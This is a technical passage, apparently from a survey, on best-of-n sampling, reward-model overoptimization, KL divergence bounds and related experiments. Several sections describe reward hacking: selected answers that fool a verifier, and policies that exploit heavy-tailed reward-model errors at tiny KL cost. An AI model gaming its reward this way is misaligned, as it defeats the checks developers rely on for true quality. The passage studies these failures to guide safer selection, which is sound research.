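The formula is also a leading-order estimate. It ignores p, replaces m_n with its upper bound √(2 ln n), and gives the point where the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct score, which need not be the n with the highest accuracy. With σ_c = 1, σ_w = 1.5, a mean gap of 1 and half of all answers correct, numerical integration gives an accuracy of 50% at n = 1, a peak of 65% at n = 5, 61% at n = 16 and 50% at n = 64. The formula's estimate of 7 is close to the true peak in this case, and a developer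 who went from 4 samples to 64 would be back to the single-sample accuracy.

In the same example, answers with very high scores are usually incorrect. With the mean incorrect score set at 0 and the mean correct score at 1, 69% of answers that score 1.8 are correct, which is the highest share at any score. The share falls to 60% at a score of 3, 37% at 4 and 12% at 5. Because the share rises to one peak and then falls, accuracy also has a single peak as n grows, after which it falls towards zero, far below the accuracy of a random answer.

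Yano and colleagues sort the possibilities into four phases that match the four patterns above. The change from n = 1 to n = 2 determines the early trend, and the upper tails determine the late one. Even in the phase where selection eventually favors correct answers, the failure rate falls more slowly than with a perfect scorer. For normal scores, it falls roughly like a power of n, whereas a perfect scorer's failure rate, (1 − p)^n, falls exponentially.

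### Measured scores of correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs from four mathematics and programming benchmarks, with 10,000 answers per pair. They scored the answers with six reward models and published the mean and variance of the scores for three combinations of benchmark and answering model, giving 18 cases across the six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases. Incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16, and both exceptions involved the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B.

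The values of n* implied by these figures vary enormously. The reward model RAMO gave Llama-3-8B's correct answers to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K an average score of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and its incorrect answers an average of −4 with a variance of 1.4, so n* is about 22. When Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored Pythia-12B's answers to the harder MATH problems, the means were much further apart relative to the difference in spread, so n* is far larger than any number of samples anyone could draw.

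Individual problems show the same range. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score and incorrect answers had a larger spread, which meets the formula's condition for eventual decline. Yet average accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 for four of the reward models. With the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy under the same reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some fall is inevitable in a group defined that way, but the result shows that a rising average can hide large losses on some prompts.

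The 71% figure probably overstates the danger, because variance measures spread in both directions and best-of-n depends only on the upper end. In 10 of the 12 cases with Llama-3-8B's answers, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed downwards, so much of their extra variance came from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. The normal curve also fitted some of the score distributions poorly. For RAMO's scores of Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, it passed a standard test of fit for 47% of the correct-answer distributions but only about 5% of the incorrect-answer distributions.

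### Heavy-tailed errors

True reward can also rise and then fall as n grows when the error is independent of answer quality, provided the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Suppose true reward is standard normal and the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Among 10,000 answers, the highest true reward is about 4, but the largest error is typically around 100. The selected answer is almost always the one with the largest error, and since errors are independent of quality, its true reward is only average. As n grows, the gain from best-of-n therefore rises at first and then shrinks towards zero. It does not become negative, although it can when incorrect answers have the wider spread.

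Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning usually penalize KL divergence from the reference policy, hoping that a model that stays close to its starting point cannot exploit the reward model much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

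This happens because a policy can raise its average score a lot by changing very little. Suppose training moves a small probability ε onto answers with errors of at least t and leaves the rest of the policy almost unchanged. The average score rises by about ε·t, and the KL divergence is about ε·ln(ε/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of giving such answers. Raising the average score by 1 requires t = 1/ε. With the heavy tail above, p is then ε², and the KL divergence is about ε·ln(1/ε), which is 0.046 nats at ε = 0.01 and 0.0009 at ε = 0.0001. A small enough ε therefore satisfies any limit on KL, and true reward barely moves because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

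Normal errors rule this out. The probability p then shrinks like e^(−t²/2), so the same rise in score requires about 1/(2ε) nats, which is 50 nats at ε = 0.01. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty can raise true reward without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same work, adds that with heavy-tailed errors, true reward stays at the reference level only if it is itself light-tailed. If true reward is also heavy-tailed, the post offers no guarantee, and true reward could even fall without limit.

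Best-of-n caps how much likelier any answer can become, which a KL limit does not do. The density n·u^(n−1) is never more than n, so selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. The policy with ε = 0.0001 made its chosen answers 10,000 times likelier, which best-of-64 cannot do. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends this kind of cap as an alternative to a KL limit because it still yields a positive gain in true reward under heavy-tailed errors. With best-of-n, however, the cap is n, so each added sample loosens it.

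Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed quantities are common elsewhere. Light tails do not guarantee that a larger n is safe. The normal scores in the previous example are light-tailed, but accuracy still collapsed because the errors depended on whether an answer was correct. The forum post's reassuring result for light tails assumes that the error is independent of true reward.

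### A bound that falls and then rises

Each of these examples assumes a particular shape for the errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the reward model's average error is small. They compare best-of-n with a better policy, the comparator, and bound the regret, which is the comparator's expected true reward minus that of best-of-n.

Their bound depends on three quantities. R is the top of the reward scale, which starts at zero. The reward-model error ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's answers. The coverage coefficient C measures how rarely the reference policy gives the comparator's answers. It is the average, over the comparator's answers, of how many times likelier the comparator is to give each one. A comparator that draws at random from the best 10% of the reference policy's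 answers has C = 10. Once n is large enough relative to C, and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The coverage term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The error term rises because selection concentrates on answers where the reward model may be wrong. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected answers is at most ε times the square root of the average squared ratio between their new and old probabilities. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so this ratio never exceeds n. Since the ratio averages 1, its square averages at most n, and the average error is at most ε√n.

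To find the n that balances the terms, leave out the logarithm and set R·C/n equal to ε√n. This gives

n = (R·C/ε)^(2/3),

and putting that back into either term gives a regret proportional to (R·C)^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). Halving the reward model's error therefore raises the balancing n by 59% and lowers the bound by 37%. A better reward model justifies more samples here, as it did in the normal model, where the only cost was compute.

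The bound is of little use for choosing n. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the balancing n is about 22, but the two terms then add up to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, even before including the omitted constant and logarithm. The analysis does show that a small average error is not enough to make a large n safe. If 0.1% of the reference policy's answers are worthless but get the highest scores, the root-mean-square error can be as low as about 0.03, yet best-of-64 picks a worthless answer 6% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

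Huang and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be improved much in general. For any n above a small constant, there are cases where regret is about ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors. In some cases, no choice of n brings regret below roughly ε^(2/3). The best guarantee possible for any selection method is proportional to ε, which is a lower rate. When ε is 0.01, for example, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046. They reach the lower rate with a pessimistic method that discounts high scores on unusual answers.

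Best-of-n can match the better rate if the comparator never makes any answer more than a fixed number of times more likely than the reference policy does. The coverage term then falls exponentially with n, so a much smaller pool is enough and the reward-model error grows less. Right-or-wrong tasks meet this condition because the ideal comparator draws only from the correct answers, making each 1/p times more likely. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why their pessimistic method often failed to beat best-of-n by a significant margin on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The choice of reward model mattered more. With Phi-3-Mini answering GSM8K problems, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% over a single sample when using the largest of four reward models, and lowered it by 5.6% when using the smallest.

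### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n more favorably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block is an author of both papers. They object that expected true reward requires a numerical scale, which nobody observes when all the data are comparisons between answers. Squared error has a similar flaw because it depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selects.

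They therefore measure success by the win rate against one fresh sample from the reference policy, judged by true reward, with a tie counting as half a win. Their measure of the reward model's error, δ, is one minus its accuracy on pairs of the reference policy's answers, leaving ties aside, so an accuracy of 73% gives δ = 0.27. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, their bound is

win rate lost relative to the comparator ≤ n·δ + E_n.

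Here E_n is the total, over all answers, of any amount by which the comparator's probability exceeds n times the reference policy's. For the comparator that draws from the best 10% of answers, E_n is 1 − n/10 when n is below 10 and zero when n is 10 or more.

Sriraman and Block then prove that no method which only samples and scores answers can guarantee a substantially better result, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure, up to a logarithmic factor. They also show that Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse than the best method when the goal is win rate. The results extend to win rates against another model, such as GPT-4, but the bound is larger if that model often gives answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

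The conclusion about best-of-n changes because a win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Huang and colleagues used rare answers with large differences in true reward to prove that best-of-n falls short on expected reward. In a win rate, missing an excellent answer counts no more than missing one that is just good enough to win. Sriraman and Block say that their result does not formally contradict the earlier one, since the assumptions differ, but they regard the earlier conclusion as a product of its assumptions.

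Their bound still has a term that rises with n, so too many samples can do harm. The bound is also very loose for real reward models. At an accuracy of 73%, n·δ passes 1 at n = 4, and a win rate cannot fall by more than 1. At n = 16, the bound is informative only if accuracy is above 94%, even without the omitted factors. Actual results can be much better than this worst case. In the normal example of the previous section, with an accuracy of 75%, the win rate had reached 90% at n = 64 and was still rising.

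Sriraman and Block propose a variant that lets developers add samples without this risk. It draws N answers, keeps the top N/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 64 and M = 16, it picks at random from the top four. As N grows with M fixed, the method approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the reference policy's answers instead of selecting increasingly extreme ones. The error term in the bound becomes M·δ, which doesn't grow with N.

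In the earlier case with a worthless top 1%, this variant with M = 16 and a very large N gives an expected true reward of 0.81, which is almost the best that ordinary best-of-n can do at any n and far better than the 0.51 of best-of-64. The developer still has to choose M, and too large an M makes the selected answer worse, just as too large an n does. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this extra protection isn't needed.

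Judging best-of-n by win rate answers the objection that it is an inherently inferior way to use an imperfect reward model, at least for developers whose goal is to win comparisons. It doesn't settle how large n should be or make win rate the right goal for every dataset. If selected answers beat a fresh sample by 0.1 in true reward in 90% of comparisons and lose by 1 in the other 10%, their win rate is 90%, but their average true reward is 0.01 lower than without selection.

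## The KL cost of a larger n

Raising n increases the KL divergence from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is good. Beirami and colleagues want this divergence small because a policy that stays close to the reference should keep most of its other abilities. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula that depends only on n.

### Deriving the formula

As before, the winner's score percentile u has density n·u^(n−1), while a single draw has density 1 at every percentile. Selection depends only on the score, so every answer at percentile u becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely as in a single draw. At n = 16, the very top answers become 16 times as likely, and the median answer becomes 1/2,048 as likely.

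KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).

Integrating by parts gives the missing average:

∫ ln u · n·u^(n−1) du = [uⁿ ln u] − ∫ u^(n−1) du = −1/n, with u running from 0 to 1.

Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | ln n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
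| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 1.00 | 4.55 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The KL divergence for best-of-n is almost a nat less than ln n, which is the value for sampling only from the top 1/n of answers. Best-of-n is less strict than that, since for large n its winner comes from the top 1/n only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's post describes ln n as a roughly correct first guess because the two procedures are similar.

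The formula does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, so even a scorer that assigned each possible answer a fixed random number would move the policy by 1.84 nats at n = 16.

### When the formula overstates the divergence

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It isn't exact because the derivation gives every answer its own point on the percentile scale, while an answer that the model writes 20% of the time takes up a fifth of that scale. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains the bound with the data processing inequality, the principle that discarding information can never increase KL divergence. The winning answer carries less information than the exact percentile of the winning draw, so the divergence between answers can't exceed the divergence between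 percentiles. Mroueh's version also covers different answers with tied scores.

The gap can be large, as in the earlier model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence is 0.46 nats at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.64. The true value can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the good answer starts with a probability of one half, which can at most double. It is already close to that limit at n = 16, while the formula keeps growing and gives 10 nats at n = 60,000.

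Ties have the same effect even if no two answers are identical. Suppose the scorer is a correctness check, one answer in five is correct, and ties are broken at random. Selection can then make any given correct answer at most five times as likely, so the divergence never exceeds ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

For long answers with distinct scores, the formula is usually close. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The error stays below 0.05 nats if no answer is more likely than about 1 in 10,000 at n = 16, or 1 in 160,000 at n = 64. Long free text easily meets this condition, but short answers often don't, as with the win-rate formula. When they had Gemma 9B, a small Google model, answer "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far off at n ≈ 20. A low sampling temperature causes the same problem because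 the model repeats itself. In the extreme case, all n candidates are identical and the true divergence is zero.

For such prompts, they propose an estimate that needs only n and ε, the reference policy's probability of the selected answer. It is close to the usual formula's value when nε is small and approaches ln(1/ε) when nε is large. For an answer with a probability of 20% at n = 16, it gives 1.49 nats, while the usual formula gives 1.84. They conjecture that the estimate is never too low on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

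### The most a given divergence can buy

However a policy chooses its answers, its KL divergence limits how much better they can be. Let r be an answer's reward, measured from the reference policy's average, and let w be how many times likelier the new policy makes that answer. The average of r under the new policy is the gain, and the average of ln w is the KL divergence. The logarithm curves downwards, so for any positive number t,

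t × gain − KL ≤ ln(average of e^(t·r)/w under the new policy).

Dividing by w turns an average over the new policy back into an average over the reference policy. If reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average of e^(t·r) there is e^(t²σ²/2), so

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use essentially this proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. For best-of-n, it gives a lower ceiling than the earlier σ√(2 ln n), because KL is smaller than ln n.

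| n | KL (nats) | Limit on the gain, √(2·KL) | Gain of best-of-n with a perfect scorer, m_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

With a perfect scorer, best-of-n achieves 91% of the largest possible gain for its KL divergence at n = 4 and about 95% at n = 60,000, so another method could do only slightly better at the same divergence. The same limit applies to gains in true reward, whichever scorer selects the answer. In the worked example with ρ = 0.71, best-of-16 has the same divergence as with a perfect scorer, 1.84 nats, but improves the answers by only 1.25σ because reward-model error wastes part of that divergence.

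Mroueh extends the limit to any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and notes that no better algorithm can exceed it. Only a reference policy with a heavier upper tail of rewards would allow more. For rewards between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit R√(KL/2). At 2 nats this equals R, the full range of the reward, so the limit is uninformative from n = 20 upwards.

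Aouad and colleagues add a second limit, based on the reward model's training data. If the training comparisons include on average k responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + k)). With k = 20, this equals the largest gain possible at a divergence of 3.04 nats, roughly that of best-of-56. Their model gives every response its own independent reward, so a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalize, so this figure is a poor guide to choosing n in practice. The logarithm is more useful because it implies that each extra nat of worthwhile divergence requires nearly three times as many comparisons.

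### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy, called the exponentially tilted policy, multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, tilting shifts the distribution upwards without changing its width, and the average reward rises by exactly σ√(2·KL), the largest gain possible at that KL divergence.

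Best-of-n is also a tilted policy, but for a different reward. It multiplies probabilities by n·u^(n−1), which equals n·e^((n−1)·ln u). Sessa and colleagues point out that this policy is the optimum of the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is ln u and β is 1/(n − 1). A larger n therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty, with β falling from 0.33 at n = 4 to 0.067 at n = 16 and 0.016 at n = 64.

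The logarithm is steepest at low percentiles. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds as much to ln u as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so this reward mostly discourages bad answers. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two features make best-of-n harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF. They may help, but best-of-n still selects any answer that the reward model wrongly ranks at the top.

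If the reward is the raw score, the two methods generally produce different policies, as Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) note in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, assuming no ties, the policies coincide exactly when the scores have a maximum and the distances below it follow an exponential distribution. The score is then a linear function of ln u.

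The policies also become similar for very long answers. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* for a simplified model that draws each token independently and sums per-token rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on recent ones. Both results hold the divergence per token fixed, so n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs n of about 148 and a 200-token answer about 22,000, so neither proof guarantees much about best-of-16. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show only that the difference per token vanishes, and the total difference over a long answer may not.

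One can also approximate the tilted policy by picking one of the n candidates at random, with odds that rise exponentially with its score. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that this rule always stays closer to the reference policy than the tilted policy does.

### Win rate for a given divergence

A policy's win rate against one fresh sample, as judged by the scorer, is the average percentile u of its answers. The highest win rate at a given divergence therefore comes from weighting each answer in proportion to e^(c·u), for a constant c. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive this optimum and compare it with best-of-n. The difference is largest at n = 2, but still under one percentage point. Their formulas give 67.6% for the optimum and 66.7% for best-of-2.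 At n = 4 the win rates are 80.4% and 80.0%, and at n = 16 both round to 94.1%.

They are so close because ln u is almost linear near u = 1, where nearly all selected answers lie once n is large. Tilting by ln u therefore has nearly the same effect as tilting by u.

Some simple rules have a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues analyse one that keeps drawing until an answer passes a fixed score. Accepting the top 16% of answers uses about 1.84 nats, the same as best-of-16. The rule's win rate is lower, at 92%, though it needs only about six draws on average instead of 16.

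All these win rates take the scorer's own verdict, not true reward.

### What the number leaves out

The formula gives the KL divergence for a whole answer, whatever its length. For best-of-64, this is 3.17 nats, or 0.3 nats per token for a ten-token answer and 0.006 for a 500-token answer. This is one reason long selected answers still read like the model's normal writing. A developer comparing the KL of best-of-n with a per-token figure from a training run first has to multiply that figure by the answer's length.

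The formula measures KL from the reference policy at its sampling temperature, so it leaves out the shift caused by the temperature itself. If every token were the 80/20 choice from the earlier temperature example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would move the model 0.08 nats per token, or about 8 nats over 100 tokens, which is more than best-of-256 adds.

We also can't tell from the KL divergence what has changed. In the earlier length example, best-of-16 would leave the average at 200 words if the score were unrelated to length, but raise it to 306 if the score were length itself. The divergence is 1.84 nats in both cases. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch similarly found that trained models' answers varied widely in length without a matching difference in estimated KL.

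For the same reason, KL is a poor way to compare methods. If a model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and training makes it open all of them that way, the divergence is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. That is slightly more than best-of-256, even though the change has no effect on quality. Reinforcement learning makes many such changes. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. When they compared policies by proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike. OpenAI's post makes the same point about the last row of the table. Reinforcement learning typically reached 10 nats in OpenAI's summarization work, while best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to get there. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, by contrast, a tiny divergence is enough to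 exploit the reward model.

Divergence in this direction can also stay low while many ordinary answers disappear. Mroueh gives the KL divergence in the other direction, from the best-of-n policy to the reference policy, as n − 1 − ln n, which is 12 nats at n = 16 and 59 at n = 64. Half of the reference policy's answers fall in the lower half of the reward model's ranking, but best-of-64 almost never returns one. A model trained on data with such gaps gets little training signal to keep producing those answers, including any that the reward model ranked too low.

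The formula describes the divergence of the selected answers, and a model trained on them can have a different divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on best-of-8 answers in the ordinary way and saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model. When Amini and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive film reviews, fine-tuning on the selected answers could not combine high reward with low divergence. A developer who wants the trained model's divergence has to measure it by sampling answers from that model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for each answer to the reference policy's. The estimate can be noisy, and matching the formula's value would not prove that the model had learned the same behaviour.

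### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the process, sampling from the newly trained model, then selecting and training again. Suppose each round trains the model to imitate the selected answers perfectly, and the reward model stays the same. After one round of best-of-n, the chance that an answer scores below percentile u of the original policy is uⁿ. The best of n such answers scores below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²). Two rounds of best-of-n are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-n², and M rounds to one round of best-of-n^M, as Sessa and colleagues observe.

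| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single n | Samples drawn per prompt | Sum of each round's own KL | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 1.27 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 12 | 1.91 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 2.55 | 4.55 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 32 | 5.09 | 10.09 |

The drift from the original policy exceeds the sum of the rounds because every round pushes in the same direction. A developer who checks each new model only against the previous one will see 0.64 nats every time, which looks harmless. Repetition also avoids the compute limit on a single large n. Eight rounds of best-of-4 take 32 samples per prompt and, in this ideal case, select as hard as best-of-65,536, with the same exposure to reward-model error.

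In practice, fine-tuning may capture only part of the selection in each round, as the Pythia result suggests, or it may add changes that selection alone would not produce. If the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, successive rounds no longer reward exactly the same errors, so they are no longer equivalent to a single n.

The drift can also be much larger on some prompts than on others. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies repeated training on mathematics problems, derives a minimum from the data processing inequality: raising the chance of a correct answer from α to η requires a KL divergence of at least

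η·ln(η/α) + (1 − η)·ln((1 − η)/(1 − α)).

Raising the model's success rate from 50% to 90% on an easy problem requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats. On a hard problem, going from 1% to 50% requires at least 1.61 nats, and going from 0.1% to 50% requires at least 2.76. A large n finds correct answers to problems the model almost never solves, and training on the winning samples has to change the model most on these problems.

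## Experiments that measured where true quality peaks

True reward can peak at three samples, peak at several thousand, or never fall, depending on how the reward model errs. Finding out which happens in practice requires judging the selected answers at many values of n. Human judges are slow and expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge instead.

### A reward model in place of people

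Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels, ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the selected answers.

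The average gold score rose with n and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

R = d(α − βd).

R is the gain over an unselected answer, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, and α and β are positive constants that differ between proxies. When d is small, R is close to αd, which resembles the jointly normal model, where the gain is roughly proportional to √KL and never falls. The β term bends the curve down as d grows.

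The slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β).

The gain at the peak, d = α/(2β), is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly labels α/(2β) as the maximum score.) If the peak is at d = 2.5, the KL divergence there is 6.25 nats, and solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

The formula also shows how much R falls when d misses the peak. If the peak is at d*, then R as a fraction of its highest value is 1 − (1 − d/d*)². The table applies this to two made-up proxies, a weak one that peaks at d = 1.5 and a stronger one at d = 2.5.

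| n | d | Share of peak gain, turning point near n = 25 | Share of peak gain, turning point near n = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 99% | 79% |
| 64 | 1.78 | 96% | 92% |
| 256 | 2.13 | 82% | 98% |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 56% | 100% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −23% | 93% |

With the stronger proxy, 64 samples give 92% of the full gain, which takes 1,400 samples to reach. With the weaker proxy, true quality peaks before 64 samples, but the drop by 64 is so small that a developer would hardly notice it. Such curves are flat over a wide range of n on either side of the peak because d grows very slowly with n.

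Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, since many formulas with two constants can follow a rise and a fall. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so watching the proxy score flatten cannot replace measuring true reward.

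They attribute most of the β term to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A feature such as length may correlate with quality among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones, which a large n is more likely to produce.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Reward-model size therefore affected both the peak gold score and the divergence at which it occurred.

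More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. On held-out pairs, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies needed almost as much data as small ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this last finding, so it may be peculiar to their set-up.

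"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Under best-of-n, equal divergence means equal n, so a developer who moved to the larger model could have kept the same n. Two sizes are too few to establish that the peak stays in the same place for other models.

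The turning point also depends on the optimization method. In a plot of gold score against proxy score, reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two scores than best-of-n did, but reached a higher peak gold score with the same kind of reward model.

### Earlier measurements by people and by an answer key

Two OpenAI experiments from 2021 did not use a gold model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to search the web and write long answers with references. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter model, chosen by the reward model, to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The preference rate for reinforcement learning against the reward model was only 58%.

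The win rate at n = 64 would be 98.5% if judged by the scores of the reward model that selected the samples. The measured rate was 68%, about 30 points lower, because of both reward-model error and disagreement among the judges, which pulls any measured win rate towards 50%. The gain was still large by the project's standards. A 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, while doubling the number of human demonstrations used to train the language model added only about 0.13 points.

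Nakano and colleagues tried n = 4, 16 and 64 to find the best mix of model size and sample count for a given amount of compute. They chose 64 for their largest model on that basis, and 16 and 4 for the smaller ones, not because quality peaked at 64. They suggest that best-of-n held up better than reinforcement learning partly because most of the comparisons came from unselected and best-of-n answers, so the reward model had been trained on more answers like the ones it scores in best-of-n.

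*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy in mathematics did fall at large n. The paper introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school problems. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the test problems rose until n reached 400, then started to fall. They suspected that larger samples included solutions that fooled the verifier.

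They used 100 solutions in most of their other tests because that captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. They graded solutions with an answer key instead of a gold model, so the fall could not have come from a gold model's errors. However, the answer key also marked some solutions correct that reached the right number by faulty reasoning, and training a language model on those would teach it to reason badly.

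### How the peak gain grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one for the gain itself. If M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the most KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

This combines the two limits from the previous section, and the smaller one applies. K comes from σ√(2·KL), and log M comes from the limit set by the number of relevant responses in the training data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses.

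They conclude that the KL budget K should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's information unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. We can apply this to best-of-n, where the KL divergence is about ln n − 1, so a budget that grows with ln M lets n grow in proportion to M. The rate they prove achievable is slower, because their construction compares every pair within a set of responses. M comparisons then rank only about √(2M) responses, so n would grow with √M. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify between three and ten times as many samples.

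The proofs don't show that exceeding the budget does harm. Their proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, so proxy gain and true gain are equal on average, and extra divergence is wasted at worst. A trained network isn't guaranteed to have this property, so the warning about overoptimization has to be based on experiments.

In their own experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold model. The proxies were open Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per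 prompt, and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n up to 8,192.

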